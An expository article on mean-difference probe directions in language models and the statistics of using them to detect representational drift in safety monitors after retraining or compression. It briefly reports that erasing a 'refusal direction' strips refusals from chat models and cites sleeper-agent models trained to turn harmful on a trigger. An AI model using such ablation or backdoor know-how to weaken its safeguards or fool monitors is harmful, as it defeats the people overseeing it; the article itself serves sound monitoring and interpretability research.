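# Mean-difference probe directions as a reference for detecting representational drift in language models

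## What a mean-difference direction is and why it is used as a reference

A mean-difference direction is a vector giving the average difference in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, between two sets of inputs. To obtain one, researchers run a language model on examples that have some concept (harmful requests, say) and on examples that lack it, average the activations over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The resulting vector points from the average without the concept to the average with it.

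Researchers also use the vector as a reference because anyone with access to the model's internals can repeat the calculation on a later version. They compute it once, compute it again after further training or compression, and treat a large difference between the two vectors as a sign that the model's representation of the concept has drifted. The technique is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Most of the evidence on its use for detecting drift dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect.

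### Activations and linear probes

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. In the usual description, given in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), each layer adds to the list the output of an attention block, which also uses earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the state of the residual stream at one layer and one token position for one input. Each activation has 1,024 numbers in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, and 5,120 in the larger Qwen2.5-32B. An activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a set of prompts forms a cloud of points.

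A linear probe is a classifier that works on such points. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and labels the concept as present if the total exceeds a threshold. Probes need only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that this makes them attractive to outside auditors. Duan (2026) writes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that probes are increasingly common in the safety systems around deployed models, where they flag harmful requests, deceptive intent or an approaching refusal with less computation than a second model would need.

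The usual measure of a probe's performance is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores above a randomly chosen example without it. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the threshold is well chosen.

When the model changes, the owner of a probe can keep the old probe or fit a new one. A frozen probe is the old probe applied unchanged, including its threshold, to the new model's activations. A fresh probe is fitted on the new model's activations and scored on examples held out from the fitting. Duan observes that deployed monitors are normally frozen while the models they monitor keep changing.

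### The calculation

Fix one layer and one token position, and write h(x) for the activation on input x. The mean-difference direction is

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the mean of h(x) over the examples with the concept and μ⁻ is the mean over the examples without it. Researchers usually divide d by its own length, which leaves a vector of length one. Arditi and colleagues point out that the undivided vector carries both the direction along which the two averages differ and the distance between them. The division keeps the direction and discards the distance.

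Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers. Two harmful requests give the points (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The harmful mean is (5, 6) and the harmless mean is (2, 2), so their difference is d = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). Used as a probe, this vector gives the first harmful point a score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and the second 9.2, while the harmless points score 3.0 and 2.6. Both harmful requests score higher than both harmless ones, so the AUC is 1, and any threshold between 3.0 and 6.4 separates the classes.

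Researchers compare two directions by taking the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of length one, this is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It equals 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the toy model is trained further and its new mean-difference direction is (0.8, 0.6). The cosine with the old direction, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. If the new direction were (0.8, −0.6) instead, the cosine would be 0. The earlier model's vector is the reference direction, and its cosine with the later model's vector is the agreement between the two models on that concept.

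### Origins, and the contrast with logistic regression

Statisticians have built classifiers from the difference between two class means since Fisher's linear discriminant of 1936. For language models, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) is the standard reference for this method, where it is called the mass-mean probe. Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2 models on simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and subtracted the mean activation on false statements from the mean on true ones. Li and colleagues had already shifted activations along a difference of means to make a model's answers more truthful before Marks and Tegmark studied the properties of the direction.

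One argument for using the difference of means is that logistic regression, the most common way to fit a linear probe, can miss the direction that represents truth. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to predict the labels as well as possible. Suppose that truth lies along one direction in activation space, and that another feature, which varies independently of truth, lies along a second direction that is not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression then tilts its weight vector to cancel the interference from the other feature, which improves classification but makes the vector a worse estimate of the truth direction. The difference of means stays on the truth direction because the other feature has the same average in both classes and cancels in the subtraction. The two methods are still closely related. Multiplying the mean difference d by the inverse of the within-class covariance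 matrix gives Fisher's discriminant, which has the same direction as the logistic regression weights when data is unlimited and both classes have equal covariance.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect a model's behaviour. They added each probe's direction to the activations on false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions computed from the statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. The mean difference beat the alternatives in seven of eight conditions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the mean difference scored 0.58 and logistic regression 0.55, and in the reverse intervention, from true to false, logistic regression scored higher, at 0.99 against 0.89. A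 mean-difference direction from text labelled only by how probable its last word was, with no factual content, also scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Probability and truth were closely correlated in the test statements, so a direction can strongly affect a model's answers without representing truth.

Arditi and colleagues applied the method to refusal. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed the difference at every layer and at each token position after the instruction, and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on. Across 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this one direction from the residual stream sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Researchers now call it the refusal direction, and studies of changed models examine it more closely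 than any other concept direction.

The mean difference has practical advantages over a fitted probe as a reference. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, calls it the simplest estimator of a separating direction, since it is determined by the two class averages and needs no optimisation. It also has no random seed, so two teams using the same model, prompts, layer and token position will get the same vector, apart from rounding. A logistic-regression probe also depends on how heavily the fit penalises large weights and how it scales the coordinates, and changing those settings between fits would look like a change in the model. Recomputing the mean difference takes one pass of the model over a few hundred prompts and a subtraction of the class averages.

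A mean-difference direction captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, including differences unrelated to the concept. Nabi wanted a direction that separates reasoning from factual recall, and first compared competition mathematics problems with trivia-style questions. Prompt length alone separated those two sets with an AUC of 0.994. After Nabi drew prompts from a wider range of sources and matched their lengths, the mean-difference direction reached an AUC of 1.00, but a classifier using only the words of the prompts reached 0.991. The direction may therefore reflect vocabulary as much as reasoning. A label such as "refusal direction" or "truth direction" is shorthand for a contrast between two particular datasets.

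### Representational drift in brains and in models

The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience. In an experiment that *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes as a landmark, Driscoll and colleagues recorded the same neurons in the parietal cortex of mice over several weeks while the animals ran a virtual maze they had already learned. The mice kept performing as before, but many neurons stopped firing at their old places in the maze and began firing at others. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) reports that 60% of the neurons with strong location tuning had changed their tuning within two weeks, and 80% within thirty days.

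Rule and colleagues also fitted linear decoders, the equivalent of linear probes, to these recordings. Decoders fitted and tested on the same day, like fresh probes, estimated the animal's position with an average error of about 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres by chance. A decoder from one day applied to another, like a frozen probe, did worse the further apart the days were. A single decoder fitted to many days at once was more accurate than these frozen decoders and less accurate than the daily ones, but still much better than random drift would have allowed. Much of the drift, though not all, was therefore along directions that mattered little for decoding position.

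Neuroscientists also had a counterpart to the reference direction. The review *The brain in motion* describes how they compared the pattern of activity across many hippocampal cells with the pattern at a chosen reference point. The correlation fell, although behaviour in the task did not change. Neuroscientists still disagree about what purpose, if any, drift serves. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* lists proposals that drift is a fault the brain must compensate for, that it makes continual learning possible, and that it timestamps experiences.

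Machine-learning researchers borrowed the term from neuroscience, and the analogy has limits. Neural codes in mice change while the animal repeats a familiar task, but the weights of a deployed language model change only when somebody retrains, compresses or otherwise edits them. Drift in a language model is therefore a difference between versions. Researchers also use the term for different quantities. Nabi measures "representation drift" without labels, as the average change in the activation on the same prompt, and uses "direction stability" for the cosine between mean-difference directions. Duan distinguishes representational drift from erasure of the signal, so drift by definition leaves the concept readable. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) treats changes in the concept directions themselves as representational drift and correlates them with changes in behaviour.

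### The practice and the questions it combines

Before a change to the model, an auditor chooses a concept, a labelled set of prompts, a layer and a token position. The auditor then computes the mean-difference direction and stores it. After the change, the auditor runs the same prompts through the new model, recomputes the direction at the same layer and token position, and calculates the cosine similarity between the two directions. A value near 1 is taken to mean that the representation was preserved, and a low value is flagged as possible drift.

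Researchers already commonly use parts of this procedure. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed truth and refusal directions in base models and in the chat models trained from them, and compared each pair by cosine. *Capsule Lens* (2026) uses cosine distance to track how far the axes of individual concepts move from the base model's axes during reinforcement learning. DiRL, a training method from Xia and colleagues that Nabi discusses, assumes stability. It extracts a direction for reasoning as against memorisation once, from the base model, and holds it fixed as an anchor throughout training. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, objects to certifying preservation from a cosine alone, because both directions are estimates with sampling error. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) comes closest to a working alarm, with a detection threshold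 of 5%, but applies the threshold to a different statistic.

A low cosine directly shows that the two estimated directions differ, but an auditor usually wants to answer three other questions.

The cosine can show whether the direction has moved, though only in the geometric sense, provided that the gap is larger than sampling error would produce in an unchanged model.

Running the frozen probe on the new model's activations tests whether the probe still works. Tsatsos explains that a probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along its weight vector, so movement at right angles to that vector doesn't affect the score. A direction can therefore turn noticeably while the probe still ranks prompts as well as before, which is roughly what Tsatsos found in models trained from a common base. A monitor in service also needs a threshold that still works. If every score shifts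 by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but the old threshold starts to flag the wrong prompts.

To check whether the concept is still there, the auditor needs a fresh probe and held-out examples from the new model. If the fresh probe succeeds where the frozen one fails, the information has survived in a different place and refitting will repair the monitor. If both fail, little linearly readable information remains at that layer, though the concept may persist in another layer or in a form that no linear probe can read. A fresh probe may also succeed by relying on vocabulary or prompt length instead of the concept. Its success also doesn't show that the model still computes or uses the concept in the same way. Nabi calls this property mechanistic stability, and testing it requires interventions on the model.

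## How far two estimates differ when the model has not changed

A mean-difference direction is computed from a limited sample of prompts, and another sample would give a somewhat different vector even if the model had not changed. To interpret a cosine of 0.9 between directions from an old model and a new one, an auditor therefore needs to know the cosine between two estimates from one unchanged model. The usual method is to split the examples randomly into two halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine between them. This cosine is the split-half agreement, which Varshney calls the noise floor.

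### The expected split-half agreement

To calculate the expected value, assume that the activations of each class are Gaussian and vary independently in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in each. Let δ be the distance between the true class means, and let ρ = δ/σ be that distance in standard deviations. Each class has n examples, so each half contains n/2 from each class.

The mean of n/2 activations has a variance of 2σ²/n in each coordinate. The estimated direction is the difference between two such means, and their variances add up to 4σ²/n. Each half therefore gives the true difference r, whose length is δ, plus an error vector of its own:

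a = r + e₁ and b = r + e₂.

The cosine between a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Multiplying out the dot product gives r·r + r·e₂ + e₁·r + e₁·e₂. The first term is δ². The other three average to zero, because the errors have mean zero and come from different examples. The squared length of a is r·r + 2r·e₁ + e₁·e₁, and its last term doesn't average to zero, since the square of an error is never negative. It adds 4σ²/n for each of the d coordinates, so the expected squared length is δ² + 4dσ²/n, and the same holds for b. Dividing the expected dot product by the expected squared length gives

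expected agreement ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

Sampling error makes both vectors longer without making them more alike. The formula is an approximation, because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages. Varshney checked it by simulating Gaussian data 300 times in each of eleven settings, with κ from 0.77 to 627 and 64 to 4,096 dimensions. In every setting, the average cosine was within 0.0015 of the formula's value. Two settings with κ = 12.5 both gave an average cosine of 0.758, although one had 512 examples and ρ = 10 and the other had 2,048 examples and ρ = 5.

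Llama-3.1-8B has width d = 4,096, and Arditi and colleagues used n = 128 prompts per class for the refusal direction. With these two values, κ = ρ²/32. A class distance of ρ = 4 then gives κ = 0.5 and an expected agreement of 0.11. The expected agreement rises to 0.67 at ρ = 16 and 0.97 at ρ = 64.

The concept can be easy to read even at the lowest of these values. Two round classes four standard deviations apart have an AUC of about 0.998 along the true direction. The agreement is low because small errors in 4,096 coordinates add up. The error vector in each half is about 11.3σ long, nearly three times the true difference of 4σ.

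Varshney describes the formula as the agreement between two independent runs of the estimator, but each run in the derivation uses only half the data. Two separate samples with n examples per class each would agree at 1/(1 + 2/κ), which is 0.20, 0.80 and 0.98 in the three cases above. The Spearman–Brown correction converts the split-half agreement R to the value for samples twice the size, 2R/(1 + R). A comparison value has to be calculated for the same sample size as the directions being compared.

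### Classes that are not round

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The derivation needs only one change to allow for this. The round cloud entered it through the expected squared length of the error, which contained dσ², the sum of the variances over all coordinates. For a class with covariance matrix Σ, that sum is the trace of the matrix, tr(Σ), so the expected agreement becomes

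1/(1 + 4 tr(Σ)/(nδ²)).

If the two classes have different covariances, tr(Σ) stands for the average of their traces. Correlations between coordinates don't affect the expected value, but they do affect how widely individual splits scatter around it. When a few coordinates account for most of the variance, as outlier coordinates often do in language models, the errors behave as if the space had far fewer dimensions, and two errors can line up by chance.

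The substitution also changes the meaning of ρ. For real data, σ is a typical spread per coordinate, and the spread along the concept's direction may be much larger, so a ρ of 60 doesn't mean the probe's scores for the two classes lie 60 standard deviations apart.

### Measured values

Varshney measured ρ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with d = 1,536, using 256 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection and 256 harmless instructions from Alpaca. At six depths, ρ was between 33 and 61, and the split-half agreement was between 0.979 and 0.994. The formula's value for the agreement was within 0.0008 of the measured one at every depth. The calculation used the average variance over all coordinates, which gives the correct trace whatever the shape of the classes, so this match doesn't show that the classes are round.

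These high values come from one model and from two sets of prompts that differ in many ways besides harmfulness. They also depended on which prompts were included. The first run included some Alpaca instructions to summarize a passage that was missing from the prompt. After Varshney removed such prompts, ρ fell from 40.9 to 34.3 at one early layer and rose from 52.5 to 56.1 at a late one. At the early layer, that change alone reduces κ by 30%, since κ depends on the square of ρ.

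An auditor also cannot reuse a value of ρ unchanged for a wider model, because ρ grows with the square root of the width if the classes stay equally far apart relative to the spread in each coordinate. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 100 examples per class, Varshney's highest value of ρ gives an expected agreement of 0.958 if left unchanged and 0.984 if scaled with the width. The ratio ρ/√d is easier to compare between models, and it ranged from 0.84 to 1.56 in Varshney's measurements.

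Agreement is much lower when the examples come from a few distinct sources. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) used recordings from ten speakers to compare emotion directions in a speech model, computing each direction once from five speakers and again from the other five. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, but "angry" from one group and "surprise" from the other had a cosine of 0.60. For "happy" the corresponding values were 0.60 and 0.59. Only "sad" was clearly distinct, with a cosine between its two directions 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion. Directions for different emotions were more similar when all of them were computed from all ten speakers, and about a third of that similarity came from the shared voices.

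The derivation assumes that examples are independent, but ten recordings of one speaker, or ten prompts made from one template, are not. If examples from one speaker or template fall into both halves, the halves share an error and the split-half agreement is too high. An auditor who wants a direction that holds for new speakers or templates has to put all the examples from each speaker or template into the same half.

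### A weaker concept can look like a rotated one

Suppose that further training reduces the class distance from ρ = 16 to ρ = 4 but does not change the concept's direction. An auditor estimates the direction in the old model from 64 examples per class and in the new model from a different 64 per class. With d = 4,096, the expected agreement between two independent estimates from samples of that size is 0.67 within the old model and 0.11 within the new one. The expected dot product of an old and a new estimate is δ₁δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the old and new distances, and the length of each estimate includes its own sampling error. The expected agreement between the models is therefore the geometric mean of the two values, √(0.67 × 0.11) = 0.27.

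A cosine of 0.27 corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees, although the true angle is zero. If the auditor had only the old model's value of 0.67 for comparison, the drop would look like a large rotation. The concept could still be read along its true direction with an AUC of about 0.998. A larger spread within the classes has the same effect as a smaller distance between them, because the formula depends only on their ratio.

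### The correction for attenuation

Psychologists faced the same problem when they correlated the results of unreliable tests. Charles Spearman published a remedy in 1904, the correction for attenuation, and Varshney presents the split-half formula as a vector version of the same argument. Call the expected agreement between two independent estimates from one model the reliability of that model's direction. If R₁ is the reliability in the old model and R₂ the reliability in the new one, then

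corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(R₁R₂).

In the example above, the denominator is 0.27 and the corrected cosine is 1, as it should be because the direction did not turn. If the true angle had been 60 degrees, the expected observed cosine would have been about 0.14, and the correction would have returned 0.5.

Both reliabilities must be for the same sample size as the observed cosine. If the auditor estimates them from halves of the examples but compares directions computed from all the examples, each reliability needs the Spearman–Brown correction first. The errors in the two models' estimated directions must also be independent, which they are not if both models processed the same prompts.

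The correction is unstable when either reliability is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the observed cosine. In one of Varshney's simulations with 4,096 dimensions, the split-half agreement averaged 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.014 between repetitions. If both models had that reliability, the division would turn a random error of 0.014 into one of 0.06. The auditor also has to estimate the denominator, and that estimate can be unreliable too. In another simulation, with 64 dimensions and a very weak concept, the average agreement was 0.16 and the standard deviation 0.12. Zero was only 1.3 standard deviations below the average, so a single split could easily give a value that is near zero or negative. A value near zero makes the quotient very large, and with a negative value the square root may not exist.

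Neuroscientists who compare models with brain recordings similarly divide a model's score by a noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. They often estimate this ceiling from split halves. When the value under the square root is negative, researchers usually replace it with zero. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that, for one common estimator based on the variance between repeated trials, this replacement biases the ceiling upwards in short recordings with weak signals, because it removes the values that are too low by chance and keeps those that are too high. A ceiling that is too high makes the corrected score too low, so in a comparison of two language models, the same error would make a stable direction look rotated.

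Averaging the reliability over many random splits reduces the error that comes from the choice of split. It can't make up for having too few examples, because all the splits draw on the same data. When the reliability is close to zero, the corrected cosine carries almost no information about whether the direction moved.

### When both models see the same prompts

Researchers usually run the same prompts through both models. Tsatsos, for example, computed the directions of each base model and its successors from the same prompts in XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe requests. An unusual prompt that shifts the old model's class mean will probably shift the new model's mean similarly, so the two estimates share much of their sampling error.

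The term e₁·e₂ in the dot product then no longer averages to zero. If θ is the true angle between the two concept directions and c is the correlation between the two error vectors, the expected cosine is approximately

√(R₁R₂) cos θ + c √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)).

When both reliabilities equal R, this simplifies to R cos θ + (1 − R)c, a weighted average of the true cosine and the correlation of the errors. The lower R is, the less the result reflects the concept and the more it reflects how similarly the two models treat the individual prompts.

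If the model has not changed, the same prompts give exactly the same vector twice, so the cosine is 1 however poor the estimate is. With ρ = 4 and 64 examples per class, that vector lies about 71 degrees from the true direction. Suppose training then turns the concept's direction by 90 degrees, while the errors in the two models' estimates keep a correlation of 0.95. The expected cosine is still 0.84. At ρ = 64, where the reliability is 0.97, the same change would give an expected cosine of 0.03 and be easy to detect.

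Shared prompts reduce false alarms from weakening but don't remove them. When ρ falls from 16 to 4 without rotation and the errors are identical in both models, the expected cosine is 0.82 instead of 0.27. It stays below 1 because the shared error makes up a larger part of the new vector than of the old one.

The correction for attenuation fails here. For the unchanged model with ρ = 4, it would divide a cosine of 1 by 0.11 and give 9, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. In less extreme cases, it can give plausible values that are still too high.

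Varshney explains that using the same prompts for both estimates does not make all their errors cancel, so a cosine below the old model's split-half agreement does not necessarily prove a rotation. The new model's activation on prompt x is h(x) + D(x), where h(x) is the old activation and D(x) is the change. The part of D that is the same for every prompt cancels when the class means are subtracted, but the part that varies from prompt to prompt remains and adds an error that only the new model's estimate contains. If there is no rotation, the expected cosine in Varshney's case of a compressed model lies between 1 and the split-half agreement, depending on how much D varies.

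Varshney therefore recommends measuring split-half agreement inside the changed model, with the same number of examples, and used this comparison for quantized copies of a model. It accounts for the new model's extra error and guards against false alarms, but it can still miss rotations when the concept is poorly estimated. In the example of the 90-degree turn, the observed 0.84 is far above the new model's split-half agreement of 0.11.

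*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares two directions within one model, using a split-half cosine as a ceiling. Liu and colleagues gave language models descriptions of 768 patients and asked for each patient's risk of diabetes. One direction captured how activations changed when the prompt raised the stated cost of a missed diagnosis from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and the other did the same for the cost of a false alarm. To get the ceiling, they divided the patients into halves, estimated the same direction in each, and took the cosine between the two estimates. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the two cost directions stayed close to its ceiling in the first 30 layers and declined to about 0.8 in later ones. Both directions came from the same patients, which raises their cosine,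 and estimates from half the patients give a lower ceiling than estimates from all of them. Both effects make the directions look more alike, so the decline in the later layers is stronger evidence that they differ than the match in the early layers is that they are the same.

An auditor with a single set of prompts can still obtain independent errors by splitting the set in half. The auditor estimates the old model's direction from the first half and the new model's from the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two cosines between the old and new directions. The same halves give the split-half agreement within each model, so all the terms in the correction for attenuation have the same sample size. The drawback is that each direction comes from only half the prompts.

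### How many examples a direction needs

Solving the formula for sample size shows that two independent estimates each need about 2dR/(ρ²(1 − R)) examples per class to agree at R. The table gives this number for d = 4,096 and round classes.

| Class distance ρ | Agreement of 0.90 | Agreement of 0.95 | Agreement of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,608 | 9,728 | 50,688 |
| 16 | 288 | 608 | 3,168 |
| 64 | 18 | 38 | 198 |

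Halving the class distance quadruples the number of examples needed, and going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about five times as many. For the harmful and harmless prompts that Varshney used, reaching 0.99 would take about 80 to 280 examples per class, depending on the layer. Subtler concepts, or prompts matched in length and vocabulary, will usually have a smaller class distance and need more examples.

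The auditor has to estimate ρ before using the table, but an estimate taken directly from the measured difference is too high because sampling error lengthens that difference. With 2,048 dimensions and 256 examples per class, the error adds 2d/n = 16 on average to the estimate of ρ². In Varshney's simulations, a true ρ of 3 was estimated as 5.00, and a true ρ of 0.5 as 4.03. Subtracting the expected error brought the estimates to 2.99 and 0.44. In the weaker case, the subtraction made the estimate of ρ² negative in 31% of the repetitions, and Varshney set those values to zero.

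The same bias may explain an observation in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. With more contrasting examples, the raw difference between the positive and negative activations became smaller, but the vectors steered the model better. A difference vector from a small sample may therefore be long mainly because of noise.

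Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how the variance of these vectors changes with sample size. A concept activation vector is computed by contrasting examples of a concept with random examples. They kept the concept examples fixed, drew between 10 and 300 random examples, computed 50 vectors at each size, and repeated the procedure ten times. In models of images, tables and text, including the small language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, the variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. For the difference of means, the variance is tr(Σ)/N. In the experiment on tables, the difference of means had the lowest variance for a given computing time among the methods they compared.

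This result covers only the error from the random examples. The total error also includes error from the concept examples, which more random examples can't reduce. Starting from 50 concept examples and 50 random ones with equal covariance traces, adding random examples without limit would only halve the total variance. Wenkmann and Garreau also warn that the constants change with the model and layer, so a sample size that suffices for one model or layer may not suffice for another.

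An auditor can also check whether a sample is large enough by computing directions from small subsets and comparing each with a direction from a much larger set. These cosines are higher than those between directions from two small samples, because the direction from the larger set contains little error. The expected cosine between two independent small samples is the square of the cosine with the larger set, so 0.9 against the larger set corresponds to about 0.81 between two small samples.

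The calculation changes when the examples come in pairs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) computed steering vectors from 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, pairing an answer that matched the behaviour with one that did not. Anything the shared question contributes equally to both activations cancels in the subtraction, so the relevant variance is that of the differences within pairs. Braun also calculated the cosine between the differences from individual pairs, which allows a rough forecast of agreement from a small pilot sample. If those cosines average p, the mean differences from two independent sets of m pairs should have a cosine of about mp/(1 + (m − 1)p). Even an average of 0.05 gives a cosine of 0.84 with 100 pairs and 0.96 with 500.

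## How the choice of coordinates, layer and token changes the cosine

The cosine between directions from two models is meaningful only if matching coordinates have the same role in both. This is roughly true of a model and a fine-tuned version of it, but not of two models trained separately. Even within one family, the cosine depends on the units of the coordinates and on the layer and token the activations come from.

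### Shared coordinates

Rotating a model's entire residual stream rotates every mean-difference direction with it. If each layer also rotates what it writes to the stream and reverses the rotation on what it reads, the model gives the same output as before for every prompt. After a random rotation, the cosine between an old direction and its rotated copy would typically be about 1/√d in size, which is 0.016 for a model with d = 4,096 dimensions. An auditor would see total drift even though the model's behavior hadn't changed. Comparing two models trained from different random starting weights raises much the same problem, because nothing in training gives them the same axes.

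There is little reason to expect fine-tuning to rotate the whole residual stream, because it changes the parent's weights in small steps, and a rotation would take coordinated changes in every layer without improving the training objective. Tsatsos cites supporting evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, who studied "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to turn harmful when a trigger appears. Their directions for detecting the trigger worked across sleeper agents with the same base model, but not across base models. Heavy training may still rotate the stream somewhat, and an auditor can check for this by fitting a rotation between the parent's activations and the fine-tuned model's.

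Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about a representation should specify which changes of coordinates change only the description. Rotating both vectors together or scaling them by the same factor preserves their cosine, but other linear changes generally alter it. Inside an attention block, a transformer compares query vectors with key vectors, and an engineer can stretch all the queries along one direction and shrink the keys to match without changing any output. Cosines between queries or between keys therefore depend partly on arbitrary choices of weights. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, so directions are safer to compare there.

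### How one large coordinate can dominate

Suppose activations have three coordinates. Across prompts, the first has a standard deviation of 100 and the other two have standard deviations of 1. The concept has no effect on the first coordinate, but with 50 prompts per class, the class means on it will differ by chance by about 100 × √(2/50) = 20. If both models process the same prompts, this difference will be almost the same in both. The estimated directions might then be (20, 3, 4) in the old model and (20, 4, −3) in the new one. The cosine between them is 400/425 = 0.94, even though the direction has turned by 90 degrees in the two coordinates that carry the concept, where the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0.

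With another sample of prompts, the chance difference might be 1 instead of 20. The cosine between (1, 3, 4) and (1, 4, −3) is then 1/26 = 0.04, although neither model has changed since the first calculation. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the problem. The first pair becomes (0.2, 3, 4) and (0.2, 4, −3), with a cosine of 0.002, and the second pair's cosine is even closer to zero.

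Real residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values, and Tsatsos found a similar effect in four model families. Each comparison paired a base model with a successor made by distillation, meaning further training on reasoning texts written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos computed the directions for unsafe against safe prompts eight times, each time leaving out a different group of related XSTest prompts. The table gives the average cosine over these eight folds under three conventions.

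| Base model | Both scaled by the base model's standard deviations | Each scaled by its own standard deviations | Raw (range over folds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.820 | 0.825 | 0.875 (0.63 to 0.99) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.911 (0.84 to 0.99) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.912 (0.75 to 1.00) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.976 (0.92 to 1.00) |

In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, although any two folds shared six of their seven prompt groups. Some of this variation may come from the layer, which could differ between folds. But the scaled cosines came from the same folds and layers, and the 95% interval around their average was only ±0.007. In the 32-billion-parameter family, the raw average corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees and the scaled average to about 31 degrees. Tsatsos declined to interpret the raw values.

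The raw cosine is still useful for measuring how similar two steering vectors are in use, because engineers apply them in raw units. But when a few coordinates unrelated to the concept contribute most of the dot product, it is a poor measure of whether the concept's direction has moved.

### Scaling, whitening and the causal inner product

Write v₁ for the old direction and v₂ for the new one. The common conventions differ only in a matrix M that weights the dot product:

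cos(v₁, v₂) = v₁ᵀMv₂ / √(v₁ᵀMv₁ · v₂ᵀMv₂).

The raw cosine uses the identity matrix, which gives every coordinate equal weight in its original units.

Scaling each coordinate i by its standard deviation sᵢ in the base model uses a diagonal matrix with entries 1/sᵢ². This treats a change of one standard deviation as equally important in every coordinate and ignores correlations between coordinates. It can also give too much weight to a coordinate that barely varies.

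Scaling each model by its own standard deviations removes changes in the scale of individual coordinates. Suppose the old direction is (1, 1), both standard deviations are 1, and fine-tuning doubles the first coordinate for every prompt. The new direction is (2, 1). With the base model's units for both vectors, the cosine is 0.95. With each model's own units, the doubling disappears and the cosine is 1. A frozen probe keeps the base model's units, so using them for both vectors is closer to how the probe is applied. The choice made little difference in Tsatsos's data, changing the cosine by at most 0.013 at the chosen layers and 0.025 at any layer.

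Whitening gives the coordinates equal variance and also removes the correlations between them. It transforms each activation h to Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix, so M = Σ⁻¹ in the formula above. For example, the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a raw cosine of 0.8, but if both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the whitened cosine is −0.36. The two directions have the same component along (1, 1), where activations vary a lot, and opposite components along (1, −1), where they vary little. Whitening shrinks the shared component and magnifies the opposing ones.

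Whitening is useful only if differences along low-variance directions matter and the auditor can estimate Σ. The 450 prompts in XSTest give a covariance matrix with at most 449 non-zero eigenvalues, far fewer than the 4,096 required for Llama-3.1-8B, so the matrix has no inverse. The auditor has to add a correction, such as a small constant on the diagonal, and the cosine then depends on the size of that correction. The auditor also has to use the same Σ for both models, because whitening each with its own covariance can rotate one set of coordinates relative to the other.

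*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) bases the weighting on the model's output instead. The model computes token probabilities from the dot products of its final activation λ with each vocabulary token's unembedding vector γ. Replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product over many other inner products.

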